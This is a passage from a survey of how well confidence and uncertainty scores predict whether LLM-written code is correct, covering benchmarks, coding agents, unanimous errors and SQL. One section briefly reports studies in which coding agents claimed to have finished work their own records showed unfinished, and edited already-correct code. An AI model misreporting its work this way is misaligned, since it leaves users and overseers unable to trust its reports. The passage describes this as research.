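| GPT-4o mini | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.349 | 0.281 | 0.51 |

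P(True) beats minimum token negentropy, the most dependable token-probability score, on four of the five models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it comes within 0.014 of functional entropy, which requires ten more programs and a judge to compare them. P(True) takes little compute and is worth trying first for a developer who writes Python and can see token probabilities. It is less dependable in other languages, with an AUROC as low as 0.53 for one model on Java.

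The two methods rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Flash-Lite and GPT-4o have the highest AUROC with P(True) and the lowest with verbalised confidence. With only five models this could be a coincidence, but it shows that a model that does well with one prompt won't necessarily do well with the other. Flash-Lite's probabilities contain information about which programs are wrong, but much of it is lost when the model has to choose one of six phrases.

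Both scores are usually too high. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 91% of the programs are correct, P(True) has almost the same calibration error as a constant score of 1. The model therefore probably gave "True" a probability close to 1 for nearly every program, and the good AUROC comes from small differences among those high probabilities. Calibration looks worse on the GPT models largely because more of their programs are wrong.

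Code that passes its tests can still be insecure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that three models also systematically overestimated how likely their code was to be secure. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference.

Self-assessment is not necessarily worse on code than on question answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models, before they tried each of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, how likely they were to solve it. The models predicted their success about as accurately as models in an earlier study had on trivia questions. On text, too, the usefulness of self-checks seems to depend on the setting. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests them on two sets of multiple-choice questions and calls them a "conditional" confidence signal.

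All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Experience helped only some of them. In one experiment, the researchers offered a model nine coding jobs in turn, chosen so that it could solve half. The model could decline any job, and it earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more jobs and earned more, mostly because they became more cautious overall rather than better at spotting jobs they would fail. Even after seeing their own results, every model predicted success on more than half of the jobs.

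### Coding agents and their own patches

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a software project over many steps. Its output is a patch, a set of changes that may include edits to several files. Checking a patch should be harder than checking a short function, because it requires knowing how the rest of the project uses the changed code.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose real programming tasks need changes to about four files on average. One agent wrote the patch, and another built on the same model estimated the patch's chance of success from 0 to 100. The second agent could read the project but not run it. The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

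| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | Reviewing the patch | Told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The average estimate is too high in every case, by 20 to 77 percentage points. A developer would get a better Brier score by ignoring the agent's estimates and always predicting the model's average success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, that would give a score of 0.23, while the agent's best score is 0.31.

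The estimates are also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide (an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing its patch), but even the upper end is below what P(True) achieved on contest problems. LiveCodeBench also mixes easy and hard problems, so a model can get a decent AUROC there just by being less confident on the hard ones. Comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong programs for the same problem could rule this out.

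All three models ranked tasks slightly better before attempting them than when reviewing the finished patch, although none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. In one task, a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent first put its chance of success at 45% because it would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After reading a tidy patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Code from a language model usually looks reasonable whether or not it works, so a reviewer who judges by appearance will approve most of it.

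Prompting the agent to look for bugs lowers its estimates, sometimes for good reason. One failed patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary added a missing field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function still left the field out, and gave it 25%.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches (by 11 and 12 points), so simple recalibration would work as well. For the other two models, estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This would mean the prompt helped them tell good patches from bad, but the sample is too small to be sure. The bug-finding prompt also costs more than twice as much as an ordinary review, at $0.52 per patch.

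A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 patches, both models were more confident in GPT-5.2-Codex's patches than in Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5.2-Codex reported 74% confidence in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini reported 91% in GPT's and 72% in its own.

Studies disagree about how a model's confidence changes during a task. Kaddour and colleagues showed one agent a quarter, half and three quarters of another agent's work and asked how likely that work was to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of cases, to an average of 17%, and fell about as much on successes as on failures. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself after each step, on the easier SWE-bench Verified, and found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went. The results may differ because an agent reading someone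 else's unfinished work sees mostly what is missing, while the agent doing the work also has a plan for finishing it. The studies also used different tasks and models.

Barkan and colleagues tested four settings with extended reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these predicted success about as well as the models without it, or worse. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at judging their finished work than at predicting the outcome after the first step. The models also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence against reasoning in general, but extra reasoning clearly isn't a reliable fix.

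Agents' behavior also suggests overconfidence, as their stated confidence does. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. All four edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents and found that the coding agents claimed to have completed work when their own records showed they had not.

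Newer agents succeed more often. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 18 models solved between 64% and 89% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With success rates this high, estimates of around 75% would be roughly correct on average, even if agents were no better than before at judging individual patches.

The remaining failures may also be harder to spot. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used language models to judge patches from 35 agent submissions on 250 tasks. On the same task, the judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from stronger agents. This is a correlation, as the paper stresses, but Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2022, when models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones if a smaller model had written them.

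## When all the samples agree on a wrong program

A model can write the same wrong program every time it gets the same prompt. Methods that measure disagreement between samples can't detect this, however accurately they compare the programs. In published measurements, unanimous or nearly unanimous errors make up between about a tenth and a half of the failures, depending on the model and the definition.

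### A task with a tempting misreading

One HumanEval task asks for the "even digits" between two integers. The only even digits are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the right answer for the inputs 10 and 12 is an empty list. A program that looks for even integers returns 10 and 12. For the inputs 2 and 8, an example in the prompt, both readings give 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Ren and colleagues sampled 100 programs for this task from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and none passed, because the programs consistently found even integers instead of even digits. The uncertainty score was only 0.0485 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what it would be if 94 programs behaved one way and six behaved another. They suggest that the training data contains far more code for finding even integers in a range than for finding even digits. They describe such overconfident errors as very common among tasks with near-zero uncertainty and no passing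 program.

Suppose a model writes eleven programs for this task and all of them look for even integers. They behave identically, so even a perfect equivalence check puts them in one group, with an entropy of 0 and a confidence of 1. A better check helps when an NLI model has grouped programs that behave differently, but these programs all behave the same. Running them on more inputs doesn't help, because all eleven return the same wrong list for each input.

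### The limit this puts on AUROC

A score based only on disagreement gives its highest confidence to every task on which the samples are unanimous, so it can't rank those tasks against each other. Let $u_w$ be the share of wrong programs that come from such tasks, and $u_c$ the same share for correct programs. Even if the score ranks everything else perfectly,

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - u_w\Bigl(1 - \frac{u_c}{2}\Bigr).$$

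A wrong program whose samples all agree ties with a correct program whose samples all agree, and ranks above a correct program whose samples disagree. If the samples all agree for 30% of the wrong programs and 90% of the correct ones, the AUROC can't exceed 0.835.

The results of Valentin and colleagues give an idea of the real limit. Disagreement among ten programs missed 31% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 34% on HumanEval. When all ten programs agree and one is wrong, they are all wrong, at least on the inputs tested, so the missed tasks must account for at least the same share of the wrong programs. With these samples, no disagreement score could therefore have an AUROC much above 0.85 on MBPP or 0.83 on HumanEval. More samples or a higher temperature would raise these limits.

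In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often nearly all of a model's samples make the same error on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. They sampled six programs per problem and looked at problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The two models are about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine how often this happens.

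### The same failure in question answering

Language models also repeat wrong answers to factual questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same as it. They tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, using four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The lower range is close to what the formula gives. If all the wrong answers are unanimous, $u_w$ is 1 and the AUROC can't exceed $u_c/2$, apart from small differences due to sampling.

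Methods that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. P(True) was still somewhat useful, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, while answer probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63. A model that always gives the same answer usually assigns it a high probability, so answer probability tends to fail on the same errors as sample agreement.

It is unknown whether unanimous errors are more common in code than in question answering. The studies use different numbers of samples, temperatures and definitions of agreement, and nobody seems to have compared the two tasks using the same models and one definition. A program has more places to vary than a two-word answer, which should make complete agreement on a mistake rarer. But a task description can contain a phrase like "even digits" that leads to the same mistake in every sample.

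The evidence on stronger models also differs between text and code. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

In Valentin and colleagues' results on code, the share of tasks with errors that disagreement missed hardly depended on the model's ability. On MBPP, it was 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% for GPT-4o and 30% for Ministral 8B, a much smaller model. On HumanEval, it was 28%, 30% and 26% respectively, although Ministral's average error was about twice Gemini's. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks are fairly easy, so the pattern may not hold for current models on harder work.

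### High token probability on failing programs

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* studies a related problem, overconfident failure, in which a program fails its tests despite a high reliability score. In most of the paper's experiments, that score is the average token probability. The samples don't have to agree for this to happen, because a model can write one wrong program with high token probabilities and a different one the next time.

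The closest measure of overconfident failure is the failure rate among the 10% of programs with the highest average token probability, which the table compares with the failure rate for all programs. The paper gives no single rate of overconfident failure because it sets no universal cut-off for a high score.

| Model | Benchmark | All programs | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | MBPP+ | 54% | 34% |
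| OpenCoder-8B | MBPP+ | 29% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-7B | BigCodeBench | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | BigCodeBench | 92% | 100% |

Token probability is useful for CodeLlama on MBPP+, uninformative for OpenCoder, and misleading for the two models on BigCodeBench. The result for CodeLlama on BigCodeBench is unlikely to be chance, since none of the programs in its most confident 25% passed. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the average token probabilities of passing and failing programs were within 0.02 of each other for all four models tested.

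Training a model to follow instructions can raise its confidence without making that confidence a better predictor of whether a program is correct. For OpenCoder on MBPP+, this training raised the average token probability of failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92. It raised the probability of passing programs about as much, and the AUROC stayed close to 0.5. For DeepSeek-Coder, confidence on failing programs also rose, but the AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

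The paper doesn't classify the errors, but it gives two examples. In one, a program that should compare every pair of elements compares only neighbours. In the other, OpenCoder's program should check whether a number is the difference of two squares, but it checks for a sum instead. The prompt for that task included an instruction to answer only if more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know". Like the even-digits programs, both programs solve a task very close to the one requested.

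A developer who gets a wrong program and tries again will often get another wrong one. After 50 attempts at each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, CodeLlama had failed to solve about 90 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder 57, and the other two models 45 to 50. The models solved most tasks either reliably or not at all. The 50 wrong programs for an unsolved task don't necessarily agree, though, because they can fail in different ways.

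### Pooling programs from several models

If one model always makes the same mistake, another may make a different one or none. Wei and colleagues use this idea in ensemble semantic entropy (ESE). They group the programs from all the models by their outputs on generated test inputs. With $L$ models, the probability of group $c$ is the average of the probabilities that the models give it, and the score is the entropy of these averages:

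$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell(c \mid x), \qquad \text{ESE}(x) = -\sum_c \bar p(c \mid x)\log \bar p(c \mid x).$$

This equals the average semantic entropy of the individual models plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much their distributions differ. If each model's samples all agree, the average entropy is zero and only the divergence between models remains.

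In one of their examples, a program must remove numbers from the end of a list until it has collected every number from 1 to k, then return the number of removals. For the list 1, 5, 2 and k = 2, the answer is 3. Three programs from Qwen3-8B counted only the numbers between 1 and k, which gives 2. Because they all made the same mistake, the model's own semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B's programs made a different mistake. If each of two models writes programs that all behave the same way, but the two models' programs behave differently from each other, ESE is log 2, or 0.69.

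ESE would also be 0.69 if one of the models were right every time. A developer could then get a warning about a correct program from a strong model just because a weaker model failed.

The table shows the correlation between uncertainty and the average share of tests passed on LiveCodeBench. A more negative correlation is better. All scores use 12 programs per problem, split equally between the models when their programs are pooled, and estimate each group's probability by counting the programs in it.

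| Model | Alone | Partner | Partner alone | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | GLM4-9B | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −0.596 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.686 | Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.668 | Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | −0.630 | gpt-oss-120B | −0.669 | −0.664 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.669 | gpt-oss-20B | −0.596 | −0.675 |

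Wei and colleagues compare the pooled score with the first model alone, which makes the gains look larger than they would against the second model alone. GLM4-9B alone does almost as well as it does when pooled with Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120B gains almost nothing from being pooled with a smaller model of the same family. The pooled score also seems to predict the average success of both models' programs, so the columns don't measure quite the same thing.

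The gains are clearer when the system uses the score to decide whether to accept an answer. The table shows the share of correct answers it accepts when it may accept only 5% or 10% of the wrong ones.

| Model | Alone, 5% | Alone, 10% | Pooled, 5% | Pooled, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 72.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18.0% | 36.0% | 48.9% | 77.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40.5% | 80.8% | 60.4% | 87.5% |

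For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B alone, the share at 10% is almost exactly twice the share at 5%. This happens when many tasks tie at the lowest uncertainty and the evaluation draws a straight line through the tie. If so, at least 10% of the wrong answers had an uncertainty of zero or close to it. For gpt-oss-20B, the tie can't include more than about 12% of the wrong answers, because a larger tie would have to include more than 100% of the correct ones. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 28%. The pooled scores don't show this doubling, so the second model seems to break many of the ties.

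### Whether different models make the same mistakes

When Wei and colleagues took three programs from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B, the share of problems with a dominant wrong group fell to 6%. Part of this drop probably comes from problems that one of the models solved, so the drop doesn't show that the models make different mistakes when both fail. Tan and colleagues compared two models' errors more directly, on question answering. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

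Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much more overlap in code. They tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The idea of combining several programs for the same task is older than language models, and so is the main objection to it, which is that the programs may fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that this often happens with programs written by separate human teams.

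Nogueira and colleagues measure overlap by comparing the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests, the expected number is $F_iF_j/T$. For example, if each program fails three of ten tests, they should share 0.9 failures by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the overlap is 3 standard deviations above chance.

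Over all pairs of programs, the average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models. Strong models had less in common with other models. For gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average was 0.80. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt told the model to be unconventional.

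As a result, voting helped less than it would have if failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected from independent failures, and the share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, while gpt-oss-120B alone reached 0.98. Adding weaker models to a strong one may therefore help with warnings without improving the program the developer gets.

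These results overstate the problem for uncertainty estimation, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, and comparing the outputs would reveal the difference. Some of the overlap also comes from hard tests that many programs fail for unrelated reasons. When the researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand, they found one problem where 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of the same flawed idea about a grid. Voting can't correct a shared mistake like this, but the programs still disagree, so an uncertainty score can help detect it.

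### Other evidence when the samples agree

Token probabilities are a weak way to tell correct programs from wrong ones when all the samples agree. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* tested 17 scores on generated programs, including token probabilities, textual comparisons and judgements by a language model. For each combination of model and benchmark, the best score had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. A model whose samples all use even integers can still assign high probability to every token of the program.

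Tests can reveal that a program is wrong even when all the samples agree, provided that the tests' expected outputs are right. Wei and colleagues built a system that either accepts an answer from two smaller models or passes the problem to a larger one. It combines ESE with the share of programs that pass the public tests supplied with contest problems. The table shows how often accepted answers were correct when the researchers removed parts of the system.

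| Basis for accepting an answer | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|
| Public tests and agreement between two models | 92.1% |
| Public tests and agreement within one model | 87.0% |
| Agreement between two models only | 74.4% |
| Public tests only | 68.4% |

Public tests contain information that doesn't come from the model, but developers often have no such tests. Tests or a formal specification written by the model may repeat its misreading of the task. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task about choosing black and white balls in which the program and a separately generated specification contain the same wrong calculation. In another task, GPT-4o usually wrote a specification so loose that it accepted both the right program and the most common wrong one.

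One remedy is to have the model also solve a transformed version of the task that needs a different algorithm, and then check whether the two solutions are consistent. For example, one task is to replace the question marks in a string so that a target's characters appear in it in order, with gaps allowed. GPT-4o solved this only 7% of the time, while its most common wrong behaviour appeared 23% of the time, so a vote would choose the wrong program. The method also generates programs that list every valid answer and programs that work backwards from an answer to the possible targets. Programs working in opposite directions are unlikely to make exactly matching mistakes, and on this task the method picked the correct program. On LiveCodeBench and CodeElo, another set of contest problems, passing such a check raised the probability that a program was correct by 16% compared with generated tests,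 reworded tasks and generated specifications.

This should work better for mistakes in the algorithm than for misunderstood words. If a model reads "even digits" as "even integers", it will probably do so in the transformed task too, and the two solutions will be consistent with each other. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* recommends asking the developer when a task is ambiguous, but a system that asks only when samples disagree would not ask in this case.

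## Differences between programming languages and kinds of task

Most of the results so far come from short Python problems. The same uncertainty scores do worse on Java and SQL, and comparing programs by running them works less well when a task involves software libraries. These differences seem to come less from the language itself than from the problems and tests used with it. Results also differ between benchmarks because models misread tasks more often when they are unclearly written.

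### Python, Java and SQL

Bouchard and colleagues applied the same scores to the same five models in all three languages. The table gives the average AUROC, with the range across the models in brackets.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.85 (0.83–0.86) | 0.67 (0.63–0.70) | 0.76 (0.67–0.84) |
| CodeBLEU | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 0.67 (0.66–0.69) | Not supported |
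| P(True) | 0.80 (0.75–0.83) | 0.60 (0.53–0.69) | 0.72 (0.65–0.82) |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.78 (0.77–0.80) | 0.65 (0.63–0.67) | 0.68 (0.62–0.71) |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.70 (0.58–0.76) | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) | 0.61 (0.53–0.68) |

Every score is worse on Java and SQL than on Python. On Java, using a language model to compare the programs is no better than using CodeBLEU. On SQL, functional entropy does best for GPT-4o mini, which solves only 21% of the problems. The researchers point out that a developer with such a weak model should switch models instead of filtering its output.

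They suggest a reason for each language. The uncertainty methods may work best on Python because models were trained on more of it and because it allows more varied solutions. Java requires a lot of fixed text, such as class declarations and types, which may make the samples more alike. SQL's constrained syntax may lead to high token probabilities whether or not a query is right.

The results for the two larger Gemini models fit the explanation that SQL syntax produces high probabilities. Sequence probability has an AUROC of only 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pro's calibration error and pass rate imply an average confidence of about 0.97, which leaves little room for confidence to differ between right and wrong queries. But the same calculation puts GPT-4o's average at 0.71 or less, so SQL syntax doesn't always produce high probabilities.

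Averaging log-probability over all the tokens in a SQL query may be one reason uncertainty methods miss errors. *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (2025) reports that a query that runs but gives the wrong answer often uses the wrong table, column or value. That one name or value may have little effect on the average, because the query has many other tokens that the syntax largely determines. The paper uses a trained model to score each part of a query separately, and this finds errors much better than average token log-probability does.

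### Java and its benchmark

The comparison between Python and Java uses different problems for each language. The Python problems come from programming contests, while the Java ones are translations of MBPP's introductory tasks. HumanEval-X allows a fairer comparison because it has the same 164 problems in several languages.

He et al. tested DSDE, their score based on running the programs, on HumanEval-X with GPT-4o mini. The AUROC was 0.757 for Python, 0.745 for Java and 0.804 for C++. When they generated inputs without using the benchmark's tests, it was between 0.70 and 0.73 for all three languages. DSDE thus works about as well on Java as on Python, and Python has no advantage from its larger share of training data. Within Python, the AUROC was 0.844 on LiveCodeBench and 0.752 on MBPP, a larger difference than between any two languages on HumanEval-X.

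*Code Is More Than Text* also used HumanEval-X, with Qwen3-Coder-30B. The table gives the AUROC for three token-entropy scores and one measure of agreement between sampled programs.

| Score | C++ | Java | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.543 | 0.624 | 0.510 | 0.582 |
| Highest entropy | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Mean of five highest | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
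| CodeBLEU, VR version | 0.572 | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.597 |

Java has the highest AUROC in every row. The differences between languages could be due to chance, because a strong model fails few of these problems. If it fails 20 of the 164, the margin of error on its AUROC is more than 0.1. The advantage of using the least certain tokens rather than the average over all tokens is more convincing, because it appears in all four languages, as it did in Python.

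The low Java scores that Bouchard and colleagues report therefore probably have more to do with MBPP than with Java. The pass rates also suggest this. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves 91% of the Python contest problems but only 53% of the introductory Java ones. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, solves 51% of the Python problems and 56% of the Java ones. All five models solve between 48% and 57% of the Java problems, so something other than ability may be limiting the stronger models.

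MBPP used to be easier for models than HumanEval. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which introduced the Java translation, found a higher pass rate on MBPP than on HumanEval for all but 6 of 57 combinations of model and language. OpenAI's Codex already solved 60.3% of MBPP in Python. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini solved 94% of HumanEval but 58% of MBPP in Python, and five attempts raised the MBPP figure only to 65%. Models have improved a great deal on HumanEval but hardly at all on MBPP, which would happen if many MBPP tasks were unclear or had faulty tests.

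Such faults would lower the AUROC of every method. The earlier example of label errors covered only wrong programs that pass their tests, but a faulty task can also fail a program that a reasonable reader would accept. Let $a$ be the share of passing programs that are really wrong, $b$ the share of failing programs that are really right, and $A$ the true AUROC. If the errors are otherwise unrelated to the score, the measured value is

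$$0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5).$$

Suppose that all of the passing Java programs and half of the failing ones are actually correct. Then $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, and each score's advantage over guessing should be half as large as with perfect labels. The table applies this reduction to the average Python results.

| Score | Python | Predicted for Java | Measured on Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
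| CodeBLEU | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A single value of $b$ reproduces the results of all five methods to within 0.05. Label errors would produce this pattern, but the value was chosen to fit the results, and nobody knows how well the methods would work on these problems with perfect labels.

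There is direct evidence of faults in MBPP, but on a smaller scale. *MHPP* (2024) attributed 18.8% of the errors it identified to the benchmark, with 10.6% due to unclear descriptions and 8.2% due to missing constraints or wrong tests. With $b = 0.19$, functional entropy would fall from 0.85 to 0.78, which explains less than half of the drop. The share of errors caused by the benchmark should be higher for newer models, because they make fewer mistakes of their own while the faulty tasks stay the same. MBPP's tests also miss some errors, such as the off-by-one errors that, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), MBPP+ catches.

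If most failures came from tasks that the model misread in the same way in every sample, Ren and colleagues' execution-based score should have done badly on Python MBPP. Yet it had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 for the four commercial models, although Ren and colleagues used a lenient "solved" label. Perhaps the original tasks leave so much unspecified that the samples differ in what they return. MBPP doesn't include function signatures, while MultiPL-E infers them from the tests, so the Java samples have less room to differ.

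Faulty labels are still the most likely main cause of the low Java results, but this is an inference. To test it, a researcher could read a sample of the Java problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed and count how many of its programs do what the problem description asks. Reading them would also show whether some failed only because they didn't fit the format the tests expect.

### Text-to-SQL and the choice of database

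A query's input is the database it runs on. Benchmarks often supply only one database for each question, so comparing queries by their results is like comparing Python programs on a single input.

In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) tested many scores on 800 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of realistic databases. GPT-4o mini wrote eight queries per question, and Richardson used the scores to predict whether the most frequent query was correct. It was correct 45% of the time.

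| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of samples with identical text | 0.675 |
| Average log-probability | 0.669 |
| Share with the same structure | 0.619 |
| Share with the same result | 0.613 |
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

For SQL, uncertainty methods that compare queries by running them do worse than methods that compare their text, the reverse of what usually happens on Python. A likely reason is that different queries can return the same result by coincidence. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) found 688 pairs of different questions in Spider, an older SQL benchmark, whose reference queries returned the same result on the supplied databases. Only about three of those pairs still matched when the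 queries were compared on several databases.

Richardson's judges read the question and the query and estimate whether the query is right, so they can catch a mistake that all eight samples share. GPT-4o mini judging its own queries is self-assessment, while the stronger judges also contribute knowledge that GPT-4o mini may lack. A judge adds less when it is weaker than the model it checks. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the queries, GPT-4o mini's AUROC as judge fell to 0.677, compared with 0.641 for identical text.

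Prompting the model to review and revise its own query was a poor substitute. Accuracy rose only from 45% to 47%, but GPT-4o mini output a confidence of at least 90% for 99% of the revised queries.

The database also affects the labels. Liu and colleagues sampled 50 queries per question from models specialised in SQL and used the share of queries that gave the most common result as the confidence score. They labelled the answers in three ways: with the supplied database, with a stricter set of several databases, and, for two of the models, with two human experts who didn't know the other labels.

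The stricter set made many errors, especially when it rejected answers. The experts judged that 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and that only about 36% of those it rejected were wrong. Many questions were ambiguous, and the researchers estimate that 17.5% had a faulty reference query. With the error rates the experts found, the formula for label errors gives even a perfect score a measured AUROC of only about 0.60, if the errors were unrelated to the score.

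For execution-based scores, errors in grouping and labeling are related, because a wrong query that returns the same result as the right one on a database is both grouped with it and labeled correct. In all 16 combinations of score and model, scores based on agreement between results looked better when the same databases supplied the labels. For the model XiYan-32B, grouping by the stricter set instead of the supplied database improved the AUROC by 0.083 under the stricter set's own labels but by only 0.015 under the experts' labels. For Kwai-32B, the gain under expert labels was 0.070, so better grouping can help. A fair test needs labels from a source that wasn't used to form the groups.

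Python evaluations could have a similar problem when they take the inputs for grouping from the benchmark's own tests, as He and colleagues do. A fault that the tests miss may then also go undetected in the grouping.

### Repairing and translating programs

Ren and colleagues' execution-based score had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.82 across eight models on the QuixBugs repair tasks, and text-based scores did as well or better for some models.

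These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because most models solve almost all 40 tasks under the lenient label. For GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROCs of all the text-based scores are multiples of 1/39, which is what a single unsolved task would give. In that case, each AUROC depends only on how the score ranks that task against the other 39.

The translation tasks in CodeNet give clearer results. The execution-based score had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.91, while average token log-probability scored below 0.5 for all seven models that provided it. That reversal may come partly from the same lenient label, which favors varied samples. Translation should suit execution-based scores, because the original program leaves little doubt about what the new one must do. But a developer who can run both programs can compare their outputs, and so has less need for an uncertainty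 score.

### Programs that use software libraries

Grouping programs by identical output is unreliable on BigCodeBench's library tasks, because a correct program may generate random numbers, or may write a file instead of returning a value.

He and colleagues therefore express a task's requirements as conditions that a program can check, and group programs by which conditions they satisfy. For a task that asks for five random names from a list, the conditions might be that the result has five entries and that each is in the list. Two programs that meet both conditions would be in the same group even if they return different names. The researchers also choose inputs that target these conditions.

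With this rule, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.668 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.844 on LiveCodeBench. Such conditions are also partial tests, because a developer who has them could reject any program that breaks one without measuring disagreement. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method would work from the task description alone.

BigCodeBench tasks involve writing a program that uses libraries, not changing an existing project. The benchmark's title mentions "diverse function calls and complex instructions". He and colleagues call it "repository-scale", meaning that its tasks resemble work on a whole software project, but the term doesn't fit well. The figure of 0.668 is better evidence about library use than about large projects.

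### Formal specifications

A formal specification is a logical statement of what a program must do, and each input-output pair either satisfies or violates it. One specification can therefore entail another in an exact sense, which isn't true of ordinary programs. The two-way entailment check from semantic entropy would be well defined for specifications, with a proof checker in place of the NLI model.

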